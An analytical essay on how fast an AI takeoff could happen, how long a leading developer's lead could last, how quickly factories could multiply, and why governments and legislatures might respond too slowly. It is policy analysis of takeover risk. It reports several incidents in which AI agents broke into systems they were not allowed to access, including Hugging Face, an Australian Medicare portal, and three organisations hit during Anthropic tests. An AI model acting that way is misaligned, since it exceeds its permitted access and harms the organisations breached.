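Suppose a company built a model that diagnosed illnesses much better than any doctor. Regulators would have to approve it as a medical device, hospitals would have to buy it and change how they work, and doctors would have to trust it enough to risk a malpractice suit. Any of them could refuse or set conditions. The company would also need courts to enforce its contracts and suppliers willing to sell it chips. Existing law covers most of these dealings, so the state could control the company without seizing it or writing a new legal code.

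Slow adoption would weaken the other scenarios too. The company that Davidson and Kokotajlo describe has to earn money before it can build its own factories, and an AI developer committed to years of spending can't wait long for customers. Workers would keep much of their bargaining power while employers reorganised. A rival state would have less reason to strike early if better AI took years to change an army.

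Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should concentrate on how people use AI and on making society more resilient, so that many separate defences limit the harm when something goes wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they contrast this with measures that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic, issued a few weeks later, arguably did all three. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all regulation. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

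### Users who needn't wait for the economy

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replies that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, not the average firm. The team considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important of these users.

An AI company can complete Narayanan and Kapoor's four steps almost at once when it uses its own models. The people who invent a new model can use it the same day, in an organisation they already control, on work that few regulators oversee. If the model speeds up AI research, the company can benefit without selling it. AI Futures Project adds that superintelligent AI could then help the company influence bureaucracies and cut the red tape that slows everyone else.

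Governments have also started to use AI without much reorganisation. In a survey of government employees that the team cites, 51% used it daily or several times a week. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include people who ask a chatbot to check a paragraph as well as those who rely on it for a case, but they show that people can start using a general-purpose assistant before their employer redesigns anything.

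Some kinds of power, such as hacking and propaganda, hardly depend on adoption because they require only a vulnerable target or an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but not about safety, because AI's most dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. A narrow acceleration would be especially worrying here, since the skills that improve software also help to break into it.

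*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the more general objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

### How defenders of the view respond

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outcome of attacks depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI, and that governments can help defenders, so they don't rely on slow adoption to stop attackers. Relying on defenders creates a problem for their wider view, because hospitals, banks and water companies have to go through the slow steps that attackers can skip. A water company may take months to repair a flaw that AI found in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is why governments should invest in resilience now, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to do so.

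They have a stronger reply about AI companies. They don't believe a company could build AI that matches people at everything just by improving algorithms in a data centre, because the system would also need time to learn from the real world. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster progress in models from wider social effects, and suggests that better AI will remove fewer of the barriers than people assume.

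AI Futures Project answers that much of this slowness comes from today's learning methods. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the decades that self-driving cars needed. AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less data, and nothing obvious prevents it from learning even more efficiently. This seems right about driving but is less convincing about drug trials, where doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients however clever the researchers are. How much a fast takeoff could change in months depends partly on how much useful knowledge requires this kind of waiting.

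Slow progress wouldn't necessarily keep power dispersed either. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. It still predicts an oligopoly of two or three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Ordinary competition law might deal with that, but only if governments enforce it.

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as his example. He still denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Their view is therefore more useful as an argument that a fast takeoff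 is unlikely than as an account of what institutions could do during one.

### What would count against each side

In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, a company develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can, faster and more cheaply. This is the clearest test of their view, but institutions would learn the result too late to prepare.

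Earlier signs would be less decisive. If software releases, company profits and drug approvals began rising as quickly as the amount of code AI writes, the barriers to adoption would be weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think. It would also count against their view if a company's capabilities kept accelerating while its compute and staff stayed level. So would evidence that AI can meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, since they predicted it would do neither. An August 2026 essay on their reading list, *at a glance*, argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They would have to give up that claim if agents began choosing research questions and answering them well without human help.

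*AI 2027* would need revising if AI did nearly all of a company's research for a year or two and progress didn't accelerate, or accelerated only on tasks that are easy to check. It would also need revising if a company had vastly better AI than anyone else and still couldn't get factories built or laws changed any faster. Kokotajlo's record gives some support to the view that adoption will be slow. His 2021 forecasts of AI's technical progress were remarkably accurate, but he has conceded that his forecasts of its social effects were mostly wrong.

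High benchmark scores wouldn't settle much, because both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Embarrassing failures wouldn't settle much either. According to the statement, neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

Surveys of firms could also miss an intelligence explosion, the event that matters most here. If one began inside a single company, the share of American firms using AI might not change for months. The two sides disagree about whether this can happen, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

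## How long a lead lasts, and whether it can be turned into factories

How many months the leader stays ahead and how much it can build in that time mostly determine whether one firm could outgrow the rest of the world and whether a rival state would have reason to strike first.

### The 2008 debate about one project and the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recounts. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.)

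Yudkowsky imagined a small team that combines others' published work with a few deep insights of its own to build an AI that can improve its own code. The AI would then keep improving without outside help until it could outcompete everyone else. He thought AI projects would share little with one another, much as separate species don't exchange genes, so a project that worked alone would lose much less than a country that stopped trading.

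Hanson thought innovation needed far more people than this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view of innovation as a chain of inventions over decades, in which gears lead to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. Farming and industry transformed the world, but the places that had them first gained only a modest advantage. Edinburgh industrialised early but didn't take over the world, and many neighbours of the first farmers copied them. Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed about 60 doublings in capability within roughly a week. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* quotes his conclusion that one AI team was quite unlikely to go "from tiny to taking over the world" in a few weeks, though he still wanted somebody to work on the possibility.

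The AI industry of 2026 doesn't fit either picture well. A leading developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, depends on suppliers on several continents, and builds on other people's published research. But only a few companies do frontier research, and if AI did that research for them, each could advance with much less outside help than Hanson expected.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His main argument was that a powerful technology usually follows a slightly worse version. Before anyone built an AI that could transform the economy, someone would have built one nearly as good, which would already have changed a great deal.

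Human evolution seems to be a counterexample to gradual progress, since chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours and almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to make a huge gain suddenly.

Even this slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. The leader would still have competitors close behind it throughout, making it hard for one company to win everything. But in a comment quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up.

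### How short leads are now

Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that Chinese open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

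These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead may be three months longer than it looks, unless its rivals do the same. A seven-week stay at the top also doesn't mean a seven-week lead, because a company can be first by a tiny margin, or lose first place while it has a better model nearly ready.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policymakers for assuming that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent one. It cites figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Some of this narrowing may be due to the tests' upper limit, because gaps between scores have to shrink as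 the scores approach 100%, even if one developer is still pulling ahead on harder tasks.

### Why a short lead could matter more in a jump

If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate, and a seven-week lead about 16 months. Some people conclude that the first developer to automate AI research would win outright. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to overcome.

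Kokotajlo used to make a similar argument. In 2019 he reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology was probably enough to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

He later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 ideas that its rivals don't, and everyone finds 100 new ideas a year, so the company is three years ahead. If everyone starts finding 1,000 a year, rivals need less than four months to find as many.

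Kokotajlo compares two developers to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them barely changes, but the second car covers it in much less time.

The gap in capability can grow, as the dominance doctrine claims, but the follower may still reach any given level only a few months after the leader. The lead in time would grow if the leader accelerated and the follower couldn't, for example because it had too few chips. Even so, Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

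### When the follower catches up

How long the gap keeps growing depends on what eventually slows the leader down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the *generation time*, which is how long AI takes to complete one cycle of improving its successor. An AI can rewrite some of its own software tools in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Progress speeds up as the generation time gets shorter, but Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to shrink to almost nothing, because most improvements need some minimum time.

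He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases. AI would first improve steadily at the speed of human research, then accelerate as machines took over the work. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, progress would stay very fast but stop accelerating. Finally, it would level off as developers reached the limits of their chips, methods or data.

Ord doesn't model a leader and a follower, but his phases suggest when the gap would close. Suppose two developers go through identical phases four months apart and learn nothing from each other. The leader's pace rises evenly from today's to ten times today's over six months, stays there for four months, and then falls to zero. If efficiency now rises sixfold a year, the leader's advantage changes as follows:

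| Months since the leader began to accelerate | Stage | Lead in months of progress at today's rate | Leader's software efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both at today's pace | 4 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | Only the leader is accelerating | 11 | 5 times |
| 6 | Leader reaches top speed | 28 | 65 times |
| 10 | Follower reaches top speed, leader levels off | 40 | 390 times |
| 12 | Follower still at top speed | 20 | 20 times |
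| 14 | Follower levels off | 0 | Equal |

At first, the follower's acceleration only slows the growth of the gap. The gap narrows once the leader runs out of improvements, and the follower then catches up in four months. For about nine and a half months, the leader is ahead by more than a year of progress at today's rate. It has to secure any lasting advantage during that time.

This example assumes that software efficiency can improve more than 50,000-fold. If it could improve only a thousandfold, the leader would level off after a little over seven months, when it was about 35 months ahead. The follower would catch up four months later.

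The follower might also level off below or above the leader, because some of the limits Ord describes depend on the AI that starts the intelligence explosion or on its basic design.

Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But according to a summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks a sharp acceleration could put the first company many years of progress ahead.

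### What spreads a lead and what preserves it

Developers behind the leader learn from it by reading its published research, hiring its staff, training their own models on its models' answers, and sometimes stealing its secrets. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a developer that can't stop a well-resourced rival from stealing its model weights is unlikely to get very far ahead. The rival would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it.

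In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models copying as closing a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower copies less as it catches up. Suppose a follower is 60 steps behind and gains 10 steps a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. At that pace, it is six months behind. But if the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because its copying would slow as the gap shrank, falling to 4 steps a month when the gap had halved.

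By the same equation, if the leader sped up from 10 steps a month to 100 and the follower's own research didn't speed up at all, the gap would grow from 60 steps towards 735. At that distance the follower would copy 98 steps a month and keep pace, about seven months behind. Copying would keep the lead in time almost constant while the gap in capability grew twelvefold.

This result depends on whether the follower can copy the same share of a much bigger gap. Secrecy could lower that share, while better AI could help followers work out what the leader had done. More compute also helps a follower catch up. In the calibrated version of Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

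A leader can protect its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for favourable rules, and keeping its best models to itself so that rivals can't learn from their answers. A reputation for being ahead also helps it attract researchers. As AI takes over research, fewer people will understand the newest methods, so rivals will have fewer people to hire and spies will have fewer to recruit. Kokotajlo expects AI research to speed up much more than spying does, though he isn't sure this would be enough to preserve a lead.

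A company that keeps its best model secret also gives up sales, and a competitor that sells an almost equally good one can use the income to buy more chips. This disadvantage matters less if the jump lasts only months, especially if the company already has the money it needs.

Two restricted releases in 2026 show what companies can withhold. In the spring, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners such as Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which used the model to strengthen their defences.

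In September, OpenAI began releasing a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Rivals could still study Astra's answers on other subjects, so this restriction protected less of OpenAI's lead than withholding the whole model would have.

Both companies restricted access for safety reasons, but a company could use the same methods to stay ahead. Neither company's restrictions stopped it from using the model in its own research. But Anthropic gave access to Google, a direct competitor, which suggests it wasn't only trying to preserve its lead. If Chinese open models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, restrictions like these give defenders roughly that long to prepare.

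### How fast factories could multiply

The leader in the example above has about nine and a half months to build something lasting. Today's economy is far too slow for that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Even if all output became new capital and nothing wore out, the stock would grow by 30% a year and take about two and a half years to double. For the stock to double every month, each dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar of output forty times as fast as it does now.

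This average understates what the most productive machines could do, because much of the world's capital consists of houses and roads, which don't build anything. Some industries can also grow much faster in wartime. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. But aircraft makers took workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

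Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought call rapid, self-reinforcing growth in factories and robots an *industrial explosion*, and expect it to happen in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and fully automated factories using today's physical technology could build copies of themselves in about a year. Eventually, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

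In nine and a half months, capital that doubles once a year grows by about 70%. If it doubles every three months it grows ninefold, and if it doubles every month it grows about 700-fold. Of these three rates, only monthly doubling would give a firm with $1 trillion of suitable capital the 400-fold increase it needs to pass the rest of the world.

A state could need far less growth. If it started with a quarter of the world's capital and everyone else's stayed the same, it would have to triple its own to match the rest of the world combined. At one doubling a year, that would take about 19 months. This helps explain why Christiano thought a major power could pull ahead even though he doubted a company could.

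The leader could start building factories while its software was still improving. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, which would give the leader a head start in factories too. Suppose both sides later had equally good AI, but the leader's factories had started growing four months earlier. The leader would have 16 times as much capital as the follower if capital doubled every month, but only 26% more if it doubled every year.

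Today's supply chains are closer to the slow end of this range. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and a new memory factory usually takes at least two years to build. Makers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill. In the United States, new power plants often wait several years to connect to the grid, and data centres and factories need permits that local opponents can delay.

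A company can avoid some of these waits. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days by using an empty factory and portable gas turbines. But other companies had already made the chips and turbines. A developer can assemble existing equipment much faster than suppliers can expand production of it.

Better AI could help chip factories waste less material and design simpler machines, and a government could waive permits, but some steps would still take time. An advanced chip, for example, spends about three months in the factory. That makes it very difficult, though not strictly impossible, for the number of robots that depend on such chips to double every month, because the factories would have to increase their capacity eightfold in each three-month cycle.

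### What to measure

To measure how long leads last, an auditor would need to know when each company first used a given capability internally and when the next company matched it, which release dates don't show.

Ord recommends asking frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times kept falling while each cycle brought similar gains, progress would be accelerating. If they stopped falling, the acceleration might be nearing its end. He cautions that growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later growth might follow a different pattern.

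Outsiders also need to know how much followers depend on copying. In Gan's calibrated model, copying initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, but that figure comes from the model's assumptions, not measurement. Restricted releases offer a partial test. If rivals matched withheld AI models as quickly as public ones, access to the answers the leader's AI gives would matter less than people think, though rivals could still be learning from former employees or stolen files.

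For factories, the key measurement is how long a set of machines takes to produce another set of equal value, including the time needed to make parts bought from elsewhere. A robot factory that assembles copies of its robots in a month but buys their chips and motors can't necessarily double every month, because it can grow only as fast as its suppliers. Waiting times for memory chips, turbines and electrical transformers would therefore be an early sign of how fast factories could multiply. If these waits stayed at a year or more after AI had automated its own research, even a large lead in software would be slow to turn into industrial capacity.

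## Whether governments can act within months

In the example above, the leader has about nine and a half months to turn better software into a lasting advantage. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to notice the jump, agree on what had happened, find legal authority to intervene, act, and make the company comply. If each of these five steps took two months, the response would take ten months and come too late.

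### How quickly anyone noticed and responded in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent account of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

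The government took longer. A US senator opened an inquiry in early September, six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and Trump named the head of his task force on 4 October, almost twelve weeks after the attack. The accord and the task force also had other causes, and neither imposed any new legal duty on OpenAI.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report of this 84 days later, on 10 September, and the case came up in parliament on 6 October. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

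The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest, and the victim disclosed it before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. An intelligence explosion might have no victim to raise the alarm. A company's researchers would see their experiments succeeding sooner, but everyone else would depend on what the company told them. Even with access to the company's data, outsiders could take a long time to agree on what had happened. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and produced only a rough estimate of how much research had sped up.

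### What companies must report about models they use internally

*Internal deployment* means the use of a model by a company's own staff. These models often have fewer safeguards than the public versions and more access, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how three laws and one American bill dealt with internal deployment as of January 2026.

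| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law doesn't define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | The same summaries, plus a register of developers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably | A general description of safety procedures, with detailed reports only for models on the market |
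| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Yes, but its ban on non-compliant models applies only to release | Code, data and model weights, on request |

The EU entry is the least certain. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act applies to most internal deployment, because it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use" and exempts only those built purely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question.

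Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's weights, but only if they already knew which company had a model worth asking about. They would have no sign of a model that a company used only internally. New York's register would list the developers but not the models they are running.

Companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single adjustment was large enough to trigger a report. The next quarterly summary should mention this, but at ten times today's pace, a quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The regulator would also have to trust the summary, since neither state requires the underlying test results or has an independent way to check them, such as the on-site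 inspectors that nuclear regulators use.

Rules on incidents are stricter. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and SB 53 gives them 15 days, and both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But developers can only report incidents they notice, and under these rules they don't have to report that a research team has doubled its speed if no accident occurred.

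Some definitions of internal deployment include only models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects this restriction because developers also do safety-critical work with models they sell. It adds that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models.

### How long a new law takes

Closing these gaps would require legislation, which usually takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a proposal that had none. Duties for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The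 amendment took eight months and came into force six days before the August 2026 deadline.

American states have been faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that does not require audits until 2028. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, but the legislature had already spent much of 2024 debating a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed.

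Eighteen months would therefore be fairly fast for a new AI law. How much AI progress would happen in that period depends on when the legislature started. In the worked example at the beginning, if it started on the first day of fully automated research, the 18 months would bring almost four years of progress at today's rate, because the pace takes most of those months to rise tenfold. If it started once the pace had reached ten times today's, they would bring 10 × 18 months, or 15 years.

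That second figure assumes that progress could continue for fifteen years. Sixfold annual gains over that period would make software about 470 billion times as efficient, and physical limits would probably stop progress well before then. In that case, the law would arrive after the explosion had ended.

| Step | Example | Time taken | Progress missed at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI links the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 7 days | 10 weeks |
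| Noticing | Australia's government receives a report of the Medicare break-in | 84 days | 2.3 years |
| Agreeing what happened | Investigators publish an account of the Hugging Face attack | 44 days | 14 months |
| Finding legal authority | RAISE Act, from bill to signature | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Acting | Trump names the head of his task force after the Hugging Face attack | 83 days | 2.3 years |
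| Enforcing | RAISE Act, from signature to taking effect | 12 months | 10 years |

A government can skip much of this if it already has a law that fits, or if it can stretch one to fit, as one government did in its June order against Anthropic.

### When legislatures have acted in weeks

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend $700 billion on banks' bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply the same day. The House approved a revised version on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours.

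In 2020 Congress acted faster still. Senators introduced the main pandemic relief bill, which cost about $2.2 trillion, on 19 March, and President Trump signed it eight days later, on 27 March. But that was 87 days after the first reports of an unknown pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December, and most of the time before the bill was introduced was spent recognising the danger.

In both crises legislators could see the damage on the news every day, and share prices fell when the House voted no. If one company's AI research took off, investors might instead push share prices up, and legislators who intervened would risk ending a boom.

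Congress was also mostly spending money, which is the easiest thing for it to do quickly. Banks and households were glad to receive it, while an AI company would have good reason to resist a limit on its research. Spending could still help with part of a fast takeoff. If office workers lost their jobs within months, Congress could send them cheques as it did in 2020.

Officials had also prepared. In April 2008, Treasury staff wrote the "Break the Glass" memo about rescuing the banks. When the insurer AIG was about to fail that September, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion under an emergency power dating from 1932. In 2020 the tax authority already had many people's bank details, so it began sending payments about two weeks after Trump signed the law. State unemployment offices with decades-old software took much longer.

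This speed gave the executive a great deal of freedom. The Treasury's 2008 draft would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress removed that clause and created a special inspector general, but by the time he took office the Treasury had paid out well over $100 billion. It had also decided to buy shares in banks instead of the mortgage assets it had told Congress it would buy, and it later used some of the money to rescue carmakers. In April 2020 Trump replaced the acting inspector general who was due to lead oversight of the pandemic money. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that over $200 billion in pandemic loans might have gone to fraudsters, though the agency itself put the figure at $36 billion.

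Besides providing money, an emergency law on AI might let a president decide who may train large models. Chan and colleagues warn that such a power, if badly designed, could let a government slow every company except one it favours. A legislature that passed the law in two weeks would have little time to notice this flaw, and some of the people described earlier as likely to misuse AI would be the ones asking for the law.

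### What officials do in war games

No government has faced a fast takeoff, but several organisations have had officials rehearse one. In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, players act as the US president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support. Players had to judge whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's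 normal procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

RAND has used the same format for other crises, including a Cyber Surprise scenario published in March 2026. In four runs of Robot Insurgency, players stressed that the government needed a response plan, and the means to carry it out, before the crisis began (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

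European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. The officials struggled to agree on what counted as a crisis, negotiated too slowly, and relied on whatever information the developer chose to share.

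In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, players run governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years, in which government policy was mostly slow and reactive and races between developers were destabilising. But the designers built the game so that companies outpace passive governments, and they also ran the sessions and wrote the paper. Because the 43 games shared one set of rules, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 43 independent ones.

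The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. About a dozen people took part in the session that *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes. One played the US president, one represented everybody working on AI safety, and the writer played a rogue AI. In another session, an unreleased AI with nearly half of the world's compute got far ahead of the others, though one player thought the Chinese side could have bargained more boldly. With so few players, one person's caution can change the result.

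Rich Girven of RAND presents the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into a field that is "still largely speculative". They can expose a problem nobody had planned for, but they can't show how likely it is or how long a real response would take. In Two Moonshots the players get their warning from spies and the company, so they never have to notice the jump themselves. They also advise a president and don't have to pass a law. Legislators sometimes take part in such exercises. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyberattack exercise that the Washington think tank held with members of two House committees on 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

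The finding that officials can't easily check a developer's claims deserves more weight than the others. It came up in separate exercises on two continents, and again in June 2026 in a real dispute between Anthropic and the government over how dangerous Anthropic's models were.

### Whether governments could use AI to keep up

Governments would have better AI too. They could use it to read every company filing on the day it arrived, compare the figures with chip purchases and electricity use, and draft a bill overnight. Chan and colleagues recommend working out in advance how to use AI safely in making policy.

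But drafting is only part of the work. Suppose a law takes twelve months: four for research and drafting, and eight for hearings, negotiation and notice periods. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the law would still take 8.4 months. With progress at ten times today's pace, that is enough time for what would now take seven years. A legislature could save time by dropping the hearings, but they exist so that people can object. AI might help people agree sooner, and Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped groups find common ground on political questions.

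A president can adopt AI faster than Congress can, so each improvement in AI could also widen the executive's advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools for the institutions that check the executive, publishing the principles that government AI follows, and requiring government AI to obey the law. These safeguards would take time to introduce.

Governments would have to get their AI from the companies they were trying to regulate. If AI progress were ten times faster than today and the leading company used its best model internally for three months before selling it, a regulator's system would be as far behind as a model two and a half years old is now. The regulator would also need to know that the model's advice about its own developer was honest. It could use a rival company's AI to check, as long as the rival was still close enough to the leader to understand what the leader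 had built.

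## Arrangements made before a jump: ownership, pacing and international control

If legislatures are too slow to write rules during a fast takeoff, they need to have the rules ready beforehand. Agreement is also easier beforehand, when nobody knows who will end up ahead.

Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and someone proposes that the winner keep half and divide the other half equally among all five. The winner would get 60 and the others 10 each. Each company still expects 20 on average and no longer risks ending up with nothing, so all five have a reason to sign. If the proposal comes after one company's chance of winning has risen to 90%, that company can expect 90 without the rule and only 55 with it, so it will refuse.

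By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already closer to winning than Meta or any newcomer, but each company still had reason to fear a rival's victory.

Enforcing an agreement is harder than getting parties to sign it, because a winner that no longer needed the others would have the same reason to break its promises as the rising state in Fearon's model. Any arrangement therefore needs a means of enforcement that still works against a party much stronger than the rest.

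### Promises to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of everything above that.

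In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, or $488 billion a year in total. But in 2019, a company that saw only a 1% chance of such profits would have put the cost of the promise at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

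The promise gets more expensive as the profits become more likely. A company that put the chance of those profits at 25% would face an expected cost of over $16 billion, or more if it expected them before 2060.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better. They prefer to start with a contract because a company can sign one without waiting for a political majority and the money could go to people in any country. They think careful drafting could close many loopholes, but concede that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks it.

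On 18 October 2026 Anthropic pledged shares instead of future profits. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company will put 5% of its shares into the fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. If those rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of 15%. At November's valuation of $1.1 trillion, the initial 5% is worth $55 billion, or about $160 per American.

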